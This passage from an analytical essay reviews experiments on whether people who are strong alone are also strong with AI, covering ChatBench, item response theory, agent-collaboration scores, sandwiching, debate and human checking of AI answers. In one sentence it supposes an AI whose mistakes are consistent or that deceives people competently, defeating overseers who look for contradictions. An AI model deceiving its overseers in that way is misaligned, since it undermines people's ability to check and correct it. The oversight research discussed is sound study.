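Average scores also miss how much texts resemble one another, because raters judge each text separately. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI's ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar. This matters when a client collects many texts and uses only the best. If the quality of the texts follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one is

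*m* + *cs*√(1 − *r*)

where *m* is the average quality, *s* is the standard deviation, *r* is the correlation in quality between any two of the texts, and *c* depends on how many there are (about 1.54 for ten). Texts that share ideas also tend to share strengths and weaknesses, which raises *r*.

Suppose the quality of texts by ten unaided writers has an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation between writers. The best text will score about 65.4 on average. If AI raises the average to 54 but also raises the correlation to 0.5, the best will score about 64.9, so a client who wants only the best text ends up with a slightly worse one. Like a forecaster who defers to the same AI as everyone else, an expert who adopts the model's draft may score as well as before but contribute less.

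Whether similarity is good or bad depends on how people will use the texts. In Chen and Chan's experiment, the model's comments brought non-experts' ads closer in meaning to experts' ads, which the researchers treat as a success. It is a success for a company that needs one competent ad, but it may be a drawback for one that wants several different ads to test against each other.

Incentives can reduce the effect. Riva and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Jo and Raghavan in which rewarding originality led writers to copy fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word. The writers' texts became more varied, but they were still less varied than texts written without AI.

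## Separating the ability to work with AI from solo skill

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of unreliable raters, and one person can answer a dozen of them in a sitting. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used such questions to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and their collaborative ability, which is how well they solve problems with a chatbot. An employer could in principle measure collaborative ability directly instead of guessing it from solo skill.

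### The questions and the people

The data cover 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They almost certainly come from the public dataset *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), because the models, subjects and procedure match. *ChatBench* uses 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models.

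The main ChatBench study had 650 paid online participants. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them one subject and one model. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. About half also answered each of the nine alone before consulting the chatbot, so the measure of solo ability uses twelve answers for them and only three for the rest.

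Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people working alone got about 56% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Llama helped almost as much as GPT-4o despite being far weaker alone. Chang and colleagues found that this was partly because people sometimes noticed the chatbot's mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

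Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but a gain over the person alone is only augmentation. Adding the gains to 56% would put people with either model above 71%, which would also count as synergy. In maths, however, Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone when the model could answer in free text. Many standard tests make a model reply with a single letter, which lowers its maths score and makes synergy easier to find.

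The raw answers also suggest smaller gains. People who answered alone first then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot, but changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. Starting from 56% accuracy, the gain would be about 18 percentage points (0.44 × 54 − 0.56 × 10). Riedl and Weidmann's estimates need not match this figure, because they adjust for question difficulty and include people who went straight to the chatbot.

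### Item response theory

Someone who gets seven easy questions right may be less able than someone who gets five hard ones right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests and exams, deals with this by placing people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, they have a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when their ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. This is the Elo formula from chess, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. One unit is worth about 174 Elo points. A computer estimates everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the record of who got which questions right.

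Riedl and Weidmann give each person a solo ability, θ, and a collaborative ability, κ. A simplified version of their model uses θ when the person works alone and κ when the person works with the chatbot. For example, suppose three imaginary people face a question of difficulty 1.

| Person | θ | Chance alone | κ | Chance with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 73% | 3 | 88% | 15 points |
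| Ben | 0 | 27% | 2 | 73% | 46 points |
| Cleo | 0 | 27% | 3.5 | 92% | 65 points |

Ben gains more than Ada but stays behind. Cleo overtakes Ada, and no test of solo ability could have distinguished Cleo from Ben.

The shape of the curve also affects who seems to gain most. If AI raised Ben's ability by only one unit, as it did Ada's, Ben's chance would still rise by 23 points, from 27% to 50%, compared with 15 points for Ada. A larger gain in percentage points therefore doesn't prove that a weaker person is better at using AI.

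### Distinct abilities can be correlated

The researchers tested whether working alone and working with AI are separate abilities by comparing how well models with one and two abilities per person predict answers. They used expected log predictive density, which sums the log probabilities a model gives to answers it was not fitted to. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the two-ability model scored 50.9 higher, with a standard error of 10.2. The difference is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

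This is strong evidence that the abilities differ, but it doesn't measure by how much. If the comparison used all of the roughly 11,000 answers that 667 people would have given under the ChatBench procedure, the improvement per answer was tiny, typically raising the probability a model assigned to the actual answer from, for example, 60% to about 60.3%. Such a small improvement doesn't prove the abilities are nearly the same, because a few answers per person give any model little data for estimating each person's abilities.

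Two abilities can be distinct and still closely related, as height and weight are. A large enough study would favour a model with two abilities over a model with one, whether the correlation between solo ability (θ) and ability with AI (κ) was 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.8, solo skill would be a good guide to results with AI. The study might favour two abilities even if the correlation were perfect. If AI halved the gaps between people's abilities, for example, a model with a single ability and the same boost for everyone would fit badly.

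An employer therefore most needs to know the correlation between solo ability (θ) and the ability to work with AI (κ), but neither Riedl and Weidmann's summary of the study nor Riedl and Rosas's account reports it. The summary does say that high-ability users performed best overall and that lower-ability users gained most. These results put *b* between 0 and −1 in the straight-line model, as in most of the experiments on writing. Riedl told Northeastern University that "high-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI" and that AI closes the gap only a little.

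*Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells a tool for measuring collaboration with AI, concludes from the same study that skill at solving problems alone doesn't predict skill at solving them with AI. This contradicts the researchers' finding that the two abilities are distinct but related.

κ would be worth measuring even if it correlated strongly with θ. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of κ among people with the same θ would still be 60% of that in the whole group. But κ is hard to measure accurately enough. If a person has an even chance of getting each question right, the standard error of their estimated ability after *n* questions is about 2/√*n* units, which is 0.67 for the nine questions answered with AI and 1.15 for the three answered alone. After three questions, the 95% interval for the person's chance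 of getting another question of that difficulty right would run from about 9% to 91%. Pooling information across people narrows this interval, mainly by pulling each estimate towards the average. The study can therefore describe how abilities vary in a population, but a test this short could not pick the best person for a job.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else knows, believes or wants. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who showed more of it did better with AI but no better alone. The AI also gave the same person better replies at moments when that person paid more attention to what information it needed.

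The researchers measured theory of mind from the messages people sent to the chatbot. In one of Riedl's examples, a user wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question, which was a sign of little perspective-taking. It was a good sign when a user admitted to being bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. According to the blog post, it was also a good sign when users asked whether the AI could be wrong, and a bad sign when they accepted its output without checking.

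The main weakness of this measure is that theory of mind and success with AI are scored from the same conversations. Someone who leaves the question out of a prompt, for whatever reason, will get both a low theory of mind score and a useless reply. A measure of how people behave with a chatbot is also likely to predict their results with one better than their results alone. So the finding that theory of mind matters only with AI may partly result from how it was measured.

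Effort, fluency in English and experience with chatbots could each explain some of the link. People who care about the 10-cent bonus, for instance, may write fuller messages and check the replies more carefully. Calibration could also explain some of it, because it helped predict who gained from AI in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues. Some signs of perspective-taking may also hide a link with solo skill. For example, people who tell the chatbot that they are bad at maths are often right, which would make theory of mind look less useful for working alone.

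The moment-to-moment changes are better evidence, because fluency and general motivation stay much the same from one question to the next. But a person may explain a question better when they already understand it, or when it is easier to put into words. An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of participants to tell the chatbot what they know and what they need. A separate test of perspective-taking would also help. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) cites one called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people choose the emotion that matches a photograph of someone's eyes. In Ming's forecasting pilot, which used a separate measure, perspective-taking predicted accuracy both with and without AI.

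Some of what looks like theory of mind may just be copying the question in full. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly when tested alone. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69%, the person's first real message was not close to the original wording, and often left out information that the chatbot needed.

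Riedl and Rosas argue that people did more than pass on the AI's answers, because they also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone (a gain of 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01). If that figure is on the ability scale, it would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to 69%. But the AI may still be able to answer a question that it fails in a standard test. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people succeeded on questions that the AI almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of them, the AI had given the right answer, perhaps because of how the person asked. Asking in a way that helps the AI answer correctly is a real contribution, but it is different from spotting the AI's mistakes, which an overseer has to do.

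Riedl and Rosas also report that AI gave no benefit to people with no theory of mind, but their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable benefit. The estimate was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. Starting from a 50% chance, that interval covers anything from a fall to 30% to a rise to 67%.

### Scores for people working with AI agents

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, estimated collaborative ability on tasks closer to ordinary work. They recruited 93 freelancers with an average of 9.6 years' experience and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets or slides. In each of 386 sessions, a worker used one of five AI agents, systems that can carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Two of the five agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, also graded everyone's results from 0 to 100. The model for the grades is

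score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise

Suppose one worker scores 80 with the first agent and 84 with the second, while another scores 70 and 74. The model would attribute 4 points to the difference between the agents and 10 to the difference between the workers. Real workers used different combinations of agents, but there was enough overlap to compare them all.

However, nobody did the tasks without AI, so an excellent accountant who is ordinary at using agents could get a high personal score just for knowing accounting. The score is therefore closer to a measure of assisted performance than of a separate ability to work with AI.

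Among the 76 workers who completed the surveys, those who called themselves more familiar with language models tended to have higher scores (rank correlation 0.297, 95% confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.49). At that correlation, the more familiar of two workers would have the higher score about 60% of the time. Comfort with delegating work to an agent predicted scores slightly less well (0.238), and the other attitudes in the survey did not reliably predict them. A modest correlation with self-reported familiarity does not justify Shao and colleagues' description of practical experience as the "primary driver" of collaboration skill.

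Sessions with more signs of skilled AI use also tended to score higher. Shao and colleagues counted these signs in the logs, using a list of 11 behaviours, and the count had a correlation of 0.26 with the session's score. The number of messages had almost no correlation with the score (0.05).

The quarter of workers with the highest personal scores beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for the quarter with the lowest scores. This gap probably overstates how much workers differ in what they can add to an AI, because the researchers calculated the personal scores from the same sessions, and workers who got lucky were more likely to land in the top quarter. Split sampling, as in the radiology study, would give a fairer figure.

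The model's estimates also seem too certain. It gives a probability above 99.9% that the top agent, Claude Cowork, is better than the second, Claude Code. Yet when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their data, Claude Cowork came first only 71% of the time. Workers' scores are probably even less certain, because each worker completed only about four sessions. Shao and colleagues warn against using the scores to screen people for jobs.

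### When using AI well requires expertise

Many ChatBench questions require little more than a clear message and a sensible reading of the reply. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the AI's first answer looked good but was badly wrong. All 20 professionals used the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute.

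Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make the predictions. It was therefore predicting its own formula, and its accuracy of around 90% or more did not measure how well it could predict who would really leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this error in their work.

The people who delegated more finished more of the task as a result, but they were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. An employer who counted finished sections would rank these people differently from one who checked whether the analysis made sense. Trust in AI was not related to the quality of the work. People's stated willingness to delegate was also a poor predictor of how involved they stayed, which is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one in CollabSkill.

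Twenty people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers present their findings as hypotheses. But the task shows why the ability to work with AI can't be wholly separate from solo skill. To notice the error, a participant had to know why a model should not be used to predict a value derived from its own inputs. Paying attention to what information the AI has would not replace that knowledge of data science.

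### Does the ability carry over to other tasks and models?

Riedl and Rosas report that, within a session, people who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also gained more on those it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). Letting each person's advantage depend on question difficulty did not improve the predictions. A single κ therefore seems enough to describe how someone does across easy and hard questions of the same type.

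If the study's data came from ChatBench, each person worked on one subject with one model in one sitting. Someone who was tired or bored that day would do worse on every kind of question. The study can't establish whether the people who did best with GPT-4o would also have done best with Llama, or whether those who did well in maths would have done well in physics. CollabSkill includes people who used several agents, but its formula assumes that a person contributes the same amount with each one. Chess offers the best evidence of a lasting ability, since players' past centaur results predicted their later ones, but that evidence covers only one game and players who chose to compete.

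Collaborative ability may also change with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger et al., 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review and found more synergy in studies where participants were told whether they had been right. Most of the studies lasted a single session and included no practice. A low κ on the first day may therefore mean only that someone has not yet learned what a particular model is good at.

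A better test would have the same people work alone and with at least two models, on several kinds of task, and then repeat this weeks later. It would mainly check whether a person's κ with one model predicts their results with another better than θ does. If κ doesn't, an employer who expects to replace the model every few months would do just as well to test people without AI.

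## People checking the answers of a stronger model

People who do well with a chatbot on test questions may still struggle to judge answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Overseers of advanced AI will have to judge such answers, often without ever learning whether they were right.

### Sandwiching

To measure how well people oversee a stronger model, researchers need answers that the overseer can't check but somebody else can. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. A method that works for the non-experts might later let experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

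Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, with answer keys in place of the experts. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, which ChatBench also used. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then 100 others without it.

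| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks there was synergy: people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Their confidence also rose, and on the exam questions it went from 54% to 80%, a larger rise than in their accuracy. When the group's combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, an advantage an overseer would rarely have.

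The table leaves out the strongest person in each group of five. Working alone, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the story questions. Both did far better than the others in their group did alone, and they beat the average of their assisted colleagues by about 9 and 12 points. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the people who matter most to an employer deciding whether to hire the best solo performers. The researchers did not compare each remaining person's solo and assisted scores, and four people per task would have been too few anyway, so the experiment can't show whom the employer should choose.

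### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-analysed these data and found a simpler explanation for some of the success. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed the same pattern. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, without much skill at questioning it.

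The message counts are weak evidence for this, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation supports it. Each question had four options, so someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A solo score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 43%. Asked directly, the model was also right 57.2% of the time. If people accepted its answer on the 57% of questions they didn't know, they would score

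0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

or 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that they achieved. This assumes that people know when they know the answer, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they don't know.

The same calculation for the story questions gives about 72%, but people reached 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story, so checking probably did help when they had something to check against.

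If people do follow this strategy, it is easy to work out what their expertise is worth. Let *S* be the share of answers a person knows and *a* the AI's accuracy on the others. Ignoring lucky guesses, assisted performance is

*T* = *S* + (1 − *S*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*S*

In the straight-line model, *b* is therefore −*a*. Suppose one person knows 80% of the answers and another knows 40%. With an AI that is right half the time, they score 90% and 70%. With one that is right 95% of the time, they score 99% and 97%. The stronger person still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points without AI to 2 points with the better AI.

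How much a person can add depends on how well they know the questions that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a specialist who knows only the remaining 5% would bring the total to 100%, slightly more than the person who knows 80% of everything would. Such knowledge becomes rarer as models improve. Current models answer far more MMLU questions correctly than the one in this experiment, so most people would now have little to add.

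### Judging answers without much relevant knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that people would know little about. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

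People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers, so there was augmentation but no synergy. Of the 192 questions the model had answered wrongly, people got 72 (38%) right. Their overall score implies that they got about 82% right when the model had answered correctly.

In 40 of those 72 cases, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions would work less well against an AI whose mistakes are consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

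Half the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They did better than the other half on the questions that the model got wrong. They also scored higher overall, 73% to 69%, but their improvement over their first answers was not reliably larger. Reading both arguments made people follow the model less, but there was no clear sign that it helped them tell when to follow it. Because the model was usually right, their final probabilities had slightly worse Brier scores. This caution would be more useful with an AI that was wrong more often.

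This experiment also can't show whom to choose. The first answers measure solo skill, but the researchers did not relate them to each person's final accuracy. With only four questions per person, a solo score would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points. People who did better on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but numeracy did not predict results in the fuller analyses.

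### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time and could search the web. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes on research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. A random half of the freelancers also received a GPT-4-generated list of points to look into.

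People given the list of suggestions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, people were on average no more accurate than if they had copied the AI's answers. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, an AI might state a rule of contract law correctly but apply it wrongly. Someone who looks up the rule will find that the AI stated it correctly, and may then trust its conclusion more. Offering later recruits a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this. People moved towards the AI's answer less when it was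 wrong, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more.

| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 10 | 73% | 12 points |
| AI answer | 53 in the original plan | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and list | 53 in the original plan | 73% | 6 points |

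Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone. If seeing the AI's answers made no difference, the two highest scores among all 116 people would both come from this group of ten less than 1% of the time. The AI's answers therefore probably held back some of the strongest researchers while helping the weakest. But the ten were recruited separately instead of being assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

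The spreads also limit how much solo skill could have affected assisted scores. A line that predicts assisted scores from solo scores can't be steeper than the ratio of their standard deviations, which here is between 4/12 and 6/12. If the ten were typical, *b* was −0.5 or lower, which could mean either a narrower gap or a reversed ranking. Nobody worked both with and without the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show which would occur.

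Professional experience in law or medicine did not predict who did better. This was a weak test, because few participants had such experience and a lawyer's knowledge would help with only half the questions. Recchia and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best researchers had worked, but this did not make the model's answers more accurate.

### Evidence without a verdict

The freelancers knew the AI's conclusion before they began their research. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people do better when the AI supplies evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of trained fact-checkers. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7%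 of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

The raters were still useful on sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people multiplied by their advantage on them:

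280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then gave raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
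|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The explanation and verdict helped most when the AI was right, but they led many raters to accept its mistakes. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from a useful quotation, and raters who saw only the quotation had to draw their own. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts also avoided over-reliance but did not make them more accurate.

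Whether to hide the AI's verdict depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, raters would do better if they saw the verdict once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than raters with either kind of help. Hiding the verdict therefore makes most sense for the difficult cases that an organisation would send to people anyway.

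With quotations and a majority vote, people were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In a later round, practised raters working without AI were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Seeing quotations no longer detectably improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The reported results imply that raters who saw the same output in the earlier round scored about 69%. Solo accuracy therefore rose by about 7 points and assisted accuracy by about 1, which would put *b* at roughly −0.85.

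This is some of the best evidence that help designed for weaker raters can harm stronger ones. But it compares groups at two different times. Jain and colleagues did not relate each rater's solo score to the same rater's assisted score, so we can't tell from their experiments which raters to choose.

### Debate and the judge's knowledge

In debate, another proposed method of scalable oversight, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. According to a review of earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues, debate has helped judges who knew less than the debaters, but brought little benefit to judges with the same knowledge. A knowledgeable judge may therefore gain less from debate without necessarily reaching worse decisions.

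Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Engels and colleagues in which AI models of varying ability judged debates. More capable judges decided correctly more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. The better judges may have known more of the answers already, which would not help on questions beyond their knowledge. Because the judges were not people, the experiment can't show which people to choose as judges.

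A judge's expectations could matter as well as their knowledge. A judge who knows or can guess which answer the AI prefers may favour that answer before the debate begins. The freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that this is a real risk even for people with plenty of time.

### Experts who redo the work

Domain experts have the opposite problem if they ignore the AI's work and redo the task themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had graded tests in computer science or psychology. An AI had graded 82 student answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grades.

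Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they could not finish, and they later described the approach as inefficient. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. After discussing the problem, participants preferred to focus on answers where a mistake was more likely or would matter more, such as those with full marks or from students just below the pass mark. Some groups also designed an interface without a button to accept each grade, because such a button would encourage people to check everything.

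An overseer who redoes the whole task and ignores the AI will do as well as they would alone, so the strongest expert is the best choice for this method. Redoing the task may be sensible when there are few items and mistakes are serious. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer could also protect against confirmation bias. But the method is impossible when the AI produces more than people can redo, and it fails when the task is too hard for them.

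Faas and colleagues studied how people approached the work. They did not measure participants' solo skill or count the AI errors they caught, and they had no comparison group of non-experts. The workshops therefore can't show whether experts make better overseers, or whether expertise led people to regrade the tests.

### Which errors reviewers still catch

Reviewers can work faster without relying blindly on the AI if they can check its claims quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students. A court issues a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. The students checked debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement, explained it and linked it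 to passages in the case file.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students were correct about 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. The assistant alone was correct about 93% of the time, and the small lead that students with the assistant had over it could be due to chance. Students were also 26% faster with the assistant.

For an overseer, the share of defective cases that reviewers catch matters more than overall accuracy. The table gives this share for the five requirements that at least one case failed.

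| Problem with the case | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, or claim too late | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request for more than the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

The assistant helped students catch many more excessive requests, but they still missed over a third of the address problems and half of the ownership problems. There were so few defective cases that most of the differences amount to one or two cases. Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. For example, when students reported a problem with the payment date, they were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it.

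Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. Jain and colleagues' raters did much worse when they saw a wrong verdict. This may be because the students could check an address or a date against a passage in the case file, whereas the raters were judging sentences on which the evidence was often unclear.

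The students also seem to have been stricter than the court. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court's attorneys have far more experience than the students, but they have only about four minutes per case and no standard checklist. Enough time and a clear checklist may matter more than experience for this kind of review.

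Each student worked either with the assistant or without it, so Worledge and colleagues had no unassisted scores for the students who used it. Their experiment supports giving reviewers this kind of assistant, but it can't show which reviewers to choose.

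## Why a stronger expert can be a weaker partner

None of the experiments in radiology, chess, forecasting, writing or answer-checking has established that people who do better alone fall behind weaker colleagues once everyone has AI. But several found that stronger people gained less from AI. The table compares the main cases.

| Study and task | Person and AI alone | Did gain fall with solo skill? | Did solo skill predict assisted performance? | Did weaker people overtake stronger ones? |
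|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: chest X-rays | AI better than most radiologists | Slightly, if at all | Yes, strongly | No |
| Krakowski and colleagues: centaur chess | AI far stronger | Yes, by a lot | Barely | No |
| Schoenegger and colleagues: forecasting quantities | Unclear | No sign of it, but a weak test | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ming: forecasting events | AI better | Not measured | Unclear | Not tested |
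| Noy and Zhang: office writing | Not compared | Yes | Yes, about half as strongly as without AI | No |
| Chen and Chan: advertising copy | Unclear | Yes, experts got worse when AI wrote the draft | Unclear | Not among the main findings |
| Riedl and Weidmann: test questions | GPT-4o better than people, Llama worse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recchia and colleagues: judging AI answers | AI better | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested |
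| Jain and colleagues: fact-checking | AI better | Probably | Not measured | Not tested |

The nearest thing to a reversal is the board-game result, which the order of the rounds could explain.

These results are averages over many people, but an employer often has to choose between two or three particular experts. A weaker expert can be the better partner even where solo skill is a good guide overall, as it was among the radiologists.

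### Room to improve, reliance and ways of working

Experts who make few mistakes have little room to improve, which probably explains much of the pattern in customer support and some of it in office writing. Having little room to improve can shrink an expert's lead over others, but it can't put the expert behind them, because someone with no room to improve is already at the top.

If the AI is far stronger than everyone and everyone follows it, they all get nearly the same result, so the strongest expert is no worse a partner than anyone else. Centaur chess is the clearest case.

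An expert who discounts an AI's advice can do worse than a novice who follows it, if the AI is more accurate than the expert. If the AI is right on 95 items out of 100, an expert who ignores it and gets 90 right will do worse than a novice who copies it. The best example is the national security forecasters who gave an algorithm less weight than lay people did. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied also discounted the AI, but there is no sign that the stronger ones discounted it more.

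Poor calibration makes people overrule the AI on the wrong items. The radiology and age-guessing experiments support this. But accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated, so poor calibration can explain why a particular radiologist is a bad partner, but not why the strongest radiologists as a group would be.

The way people use the AI can also cause a loss, as with the expert copywriters who started from the AI's draft and the practised fact-checkers who saw its verdict. In both cases, changing the process might remove the loss, so it isn't necessarily a fixed trait of the expert.

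### Error overlap

These explanations all leave out which items the expert gets wrong. A weaker expert can be more useful than a stronger one if they have less error overlap with the AI, meaning they are less often wrong on the same items as the AI.

Suppose an AI is right on 88 of 100 items, each with two possible answers. Expert A is right on 90 and expert B on 85. The experts also differ in which items they get wrong.

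| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 87 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 1 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 3 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 5 |

When the person and the AI agree, the team keeps their answer. When they disagree, the person has to choose a side. If each expert chooses the right side with probability *p*, the teams' expected scores are

A's team = 87 + 4*p*

B's team = 78 + 17*p*

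B is the better partner when 13*p* is greater than 9, or *p* is above about 0.69. At *p* = 0.8, B's team scores 91.6 and A's scores 90.2, even though B alone gets five fewer items right than A alone. At *p* = 0.6, A's team scores higher, with 89.4 to B's 88.2.

Shared errors limit how well each team can do. A shares nine of the AI's twelve errors, so A's team can't score above 91 even with perfect judgment, while B's team could reach 95. With only two possible answers, an expert and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so nobody has a reason to check it.

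Judgment determines how close the team gets to that limit. B disagrees with the AI more than four times as often as A does, which creates more chances both to correct a mistake and to overrule a right answer. If both experts settled disagreements by tossing a coin, B's team would score 86.5, worse than the AI alone, and A's would score 89.

Giving both experts the same *p* also favours B. If A always keeps the original answer, A will be right in three of the four disagreements and score 90, without having to judge the AI's advice. If B always defers to the AI, B will be right in 10 of 17 disagreements and score 88. To beat A's 90, B has to choose correctly in more than 12 of the 17, or about 71%. Making different mistakes from the AI helps B only if B can recognise many of the cases where the AI is wrong.

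### How much overlap there is in practice

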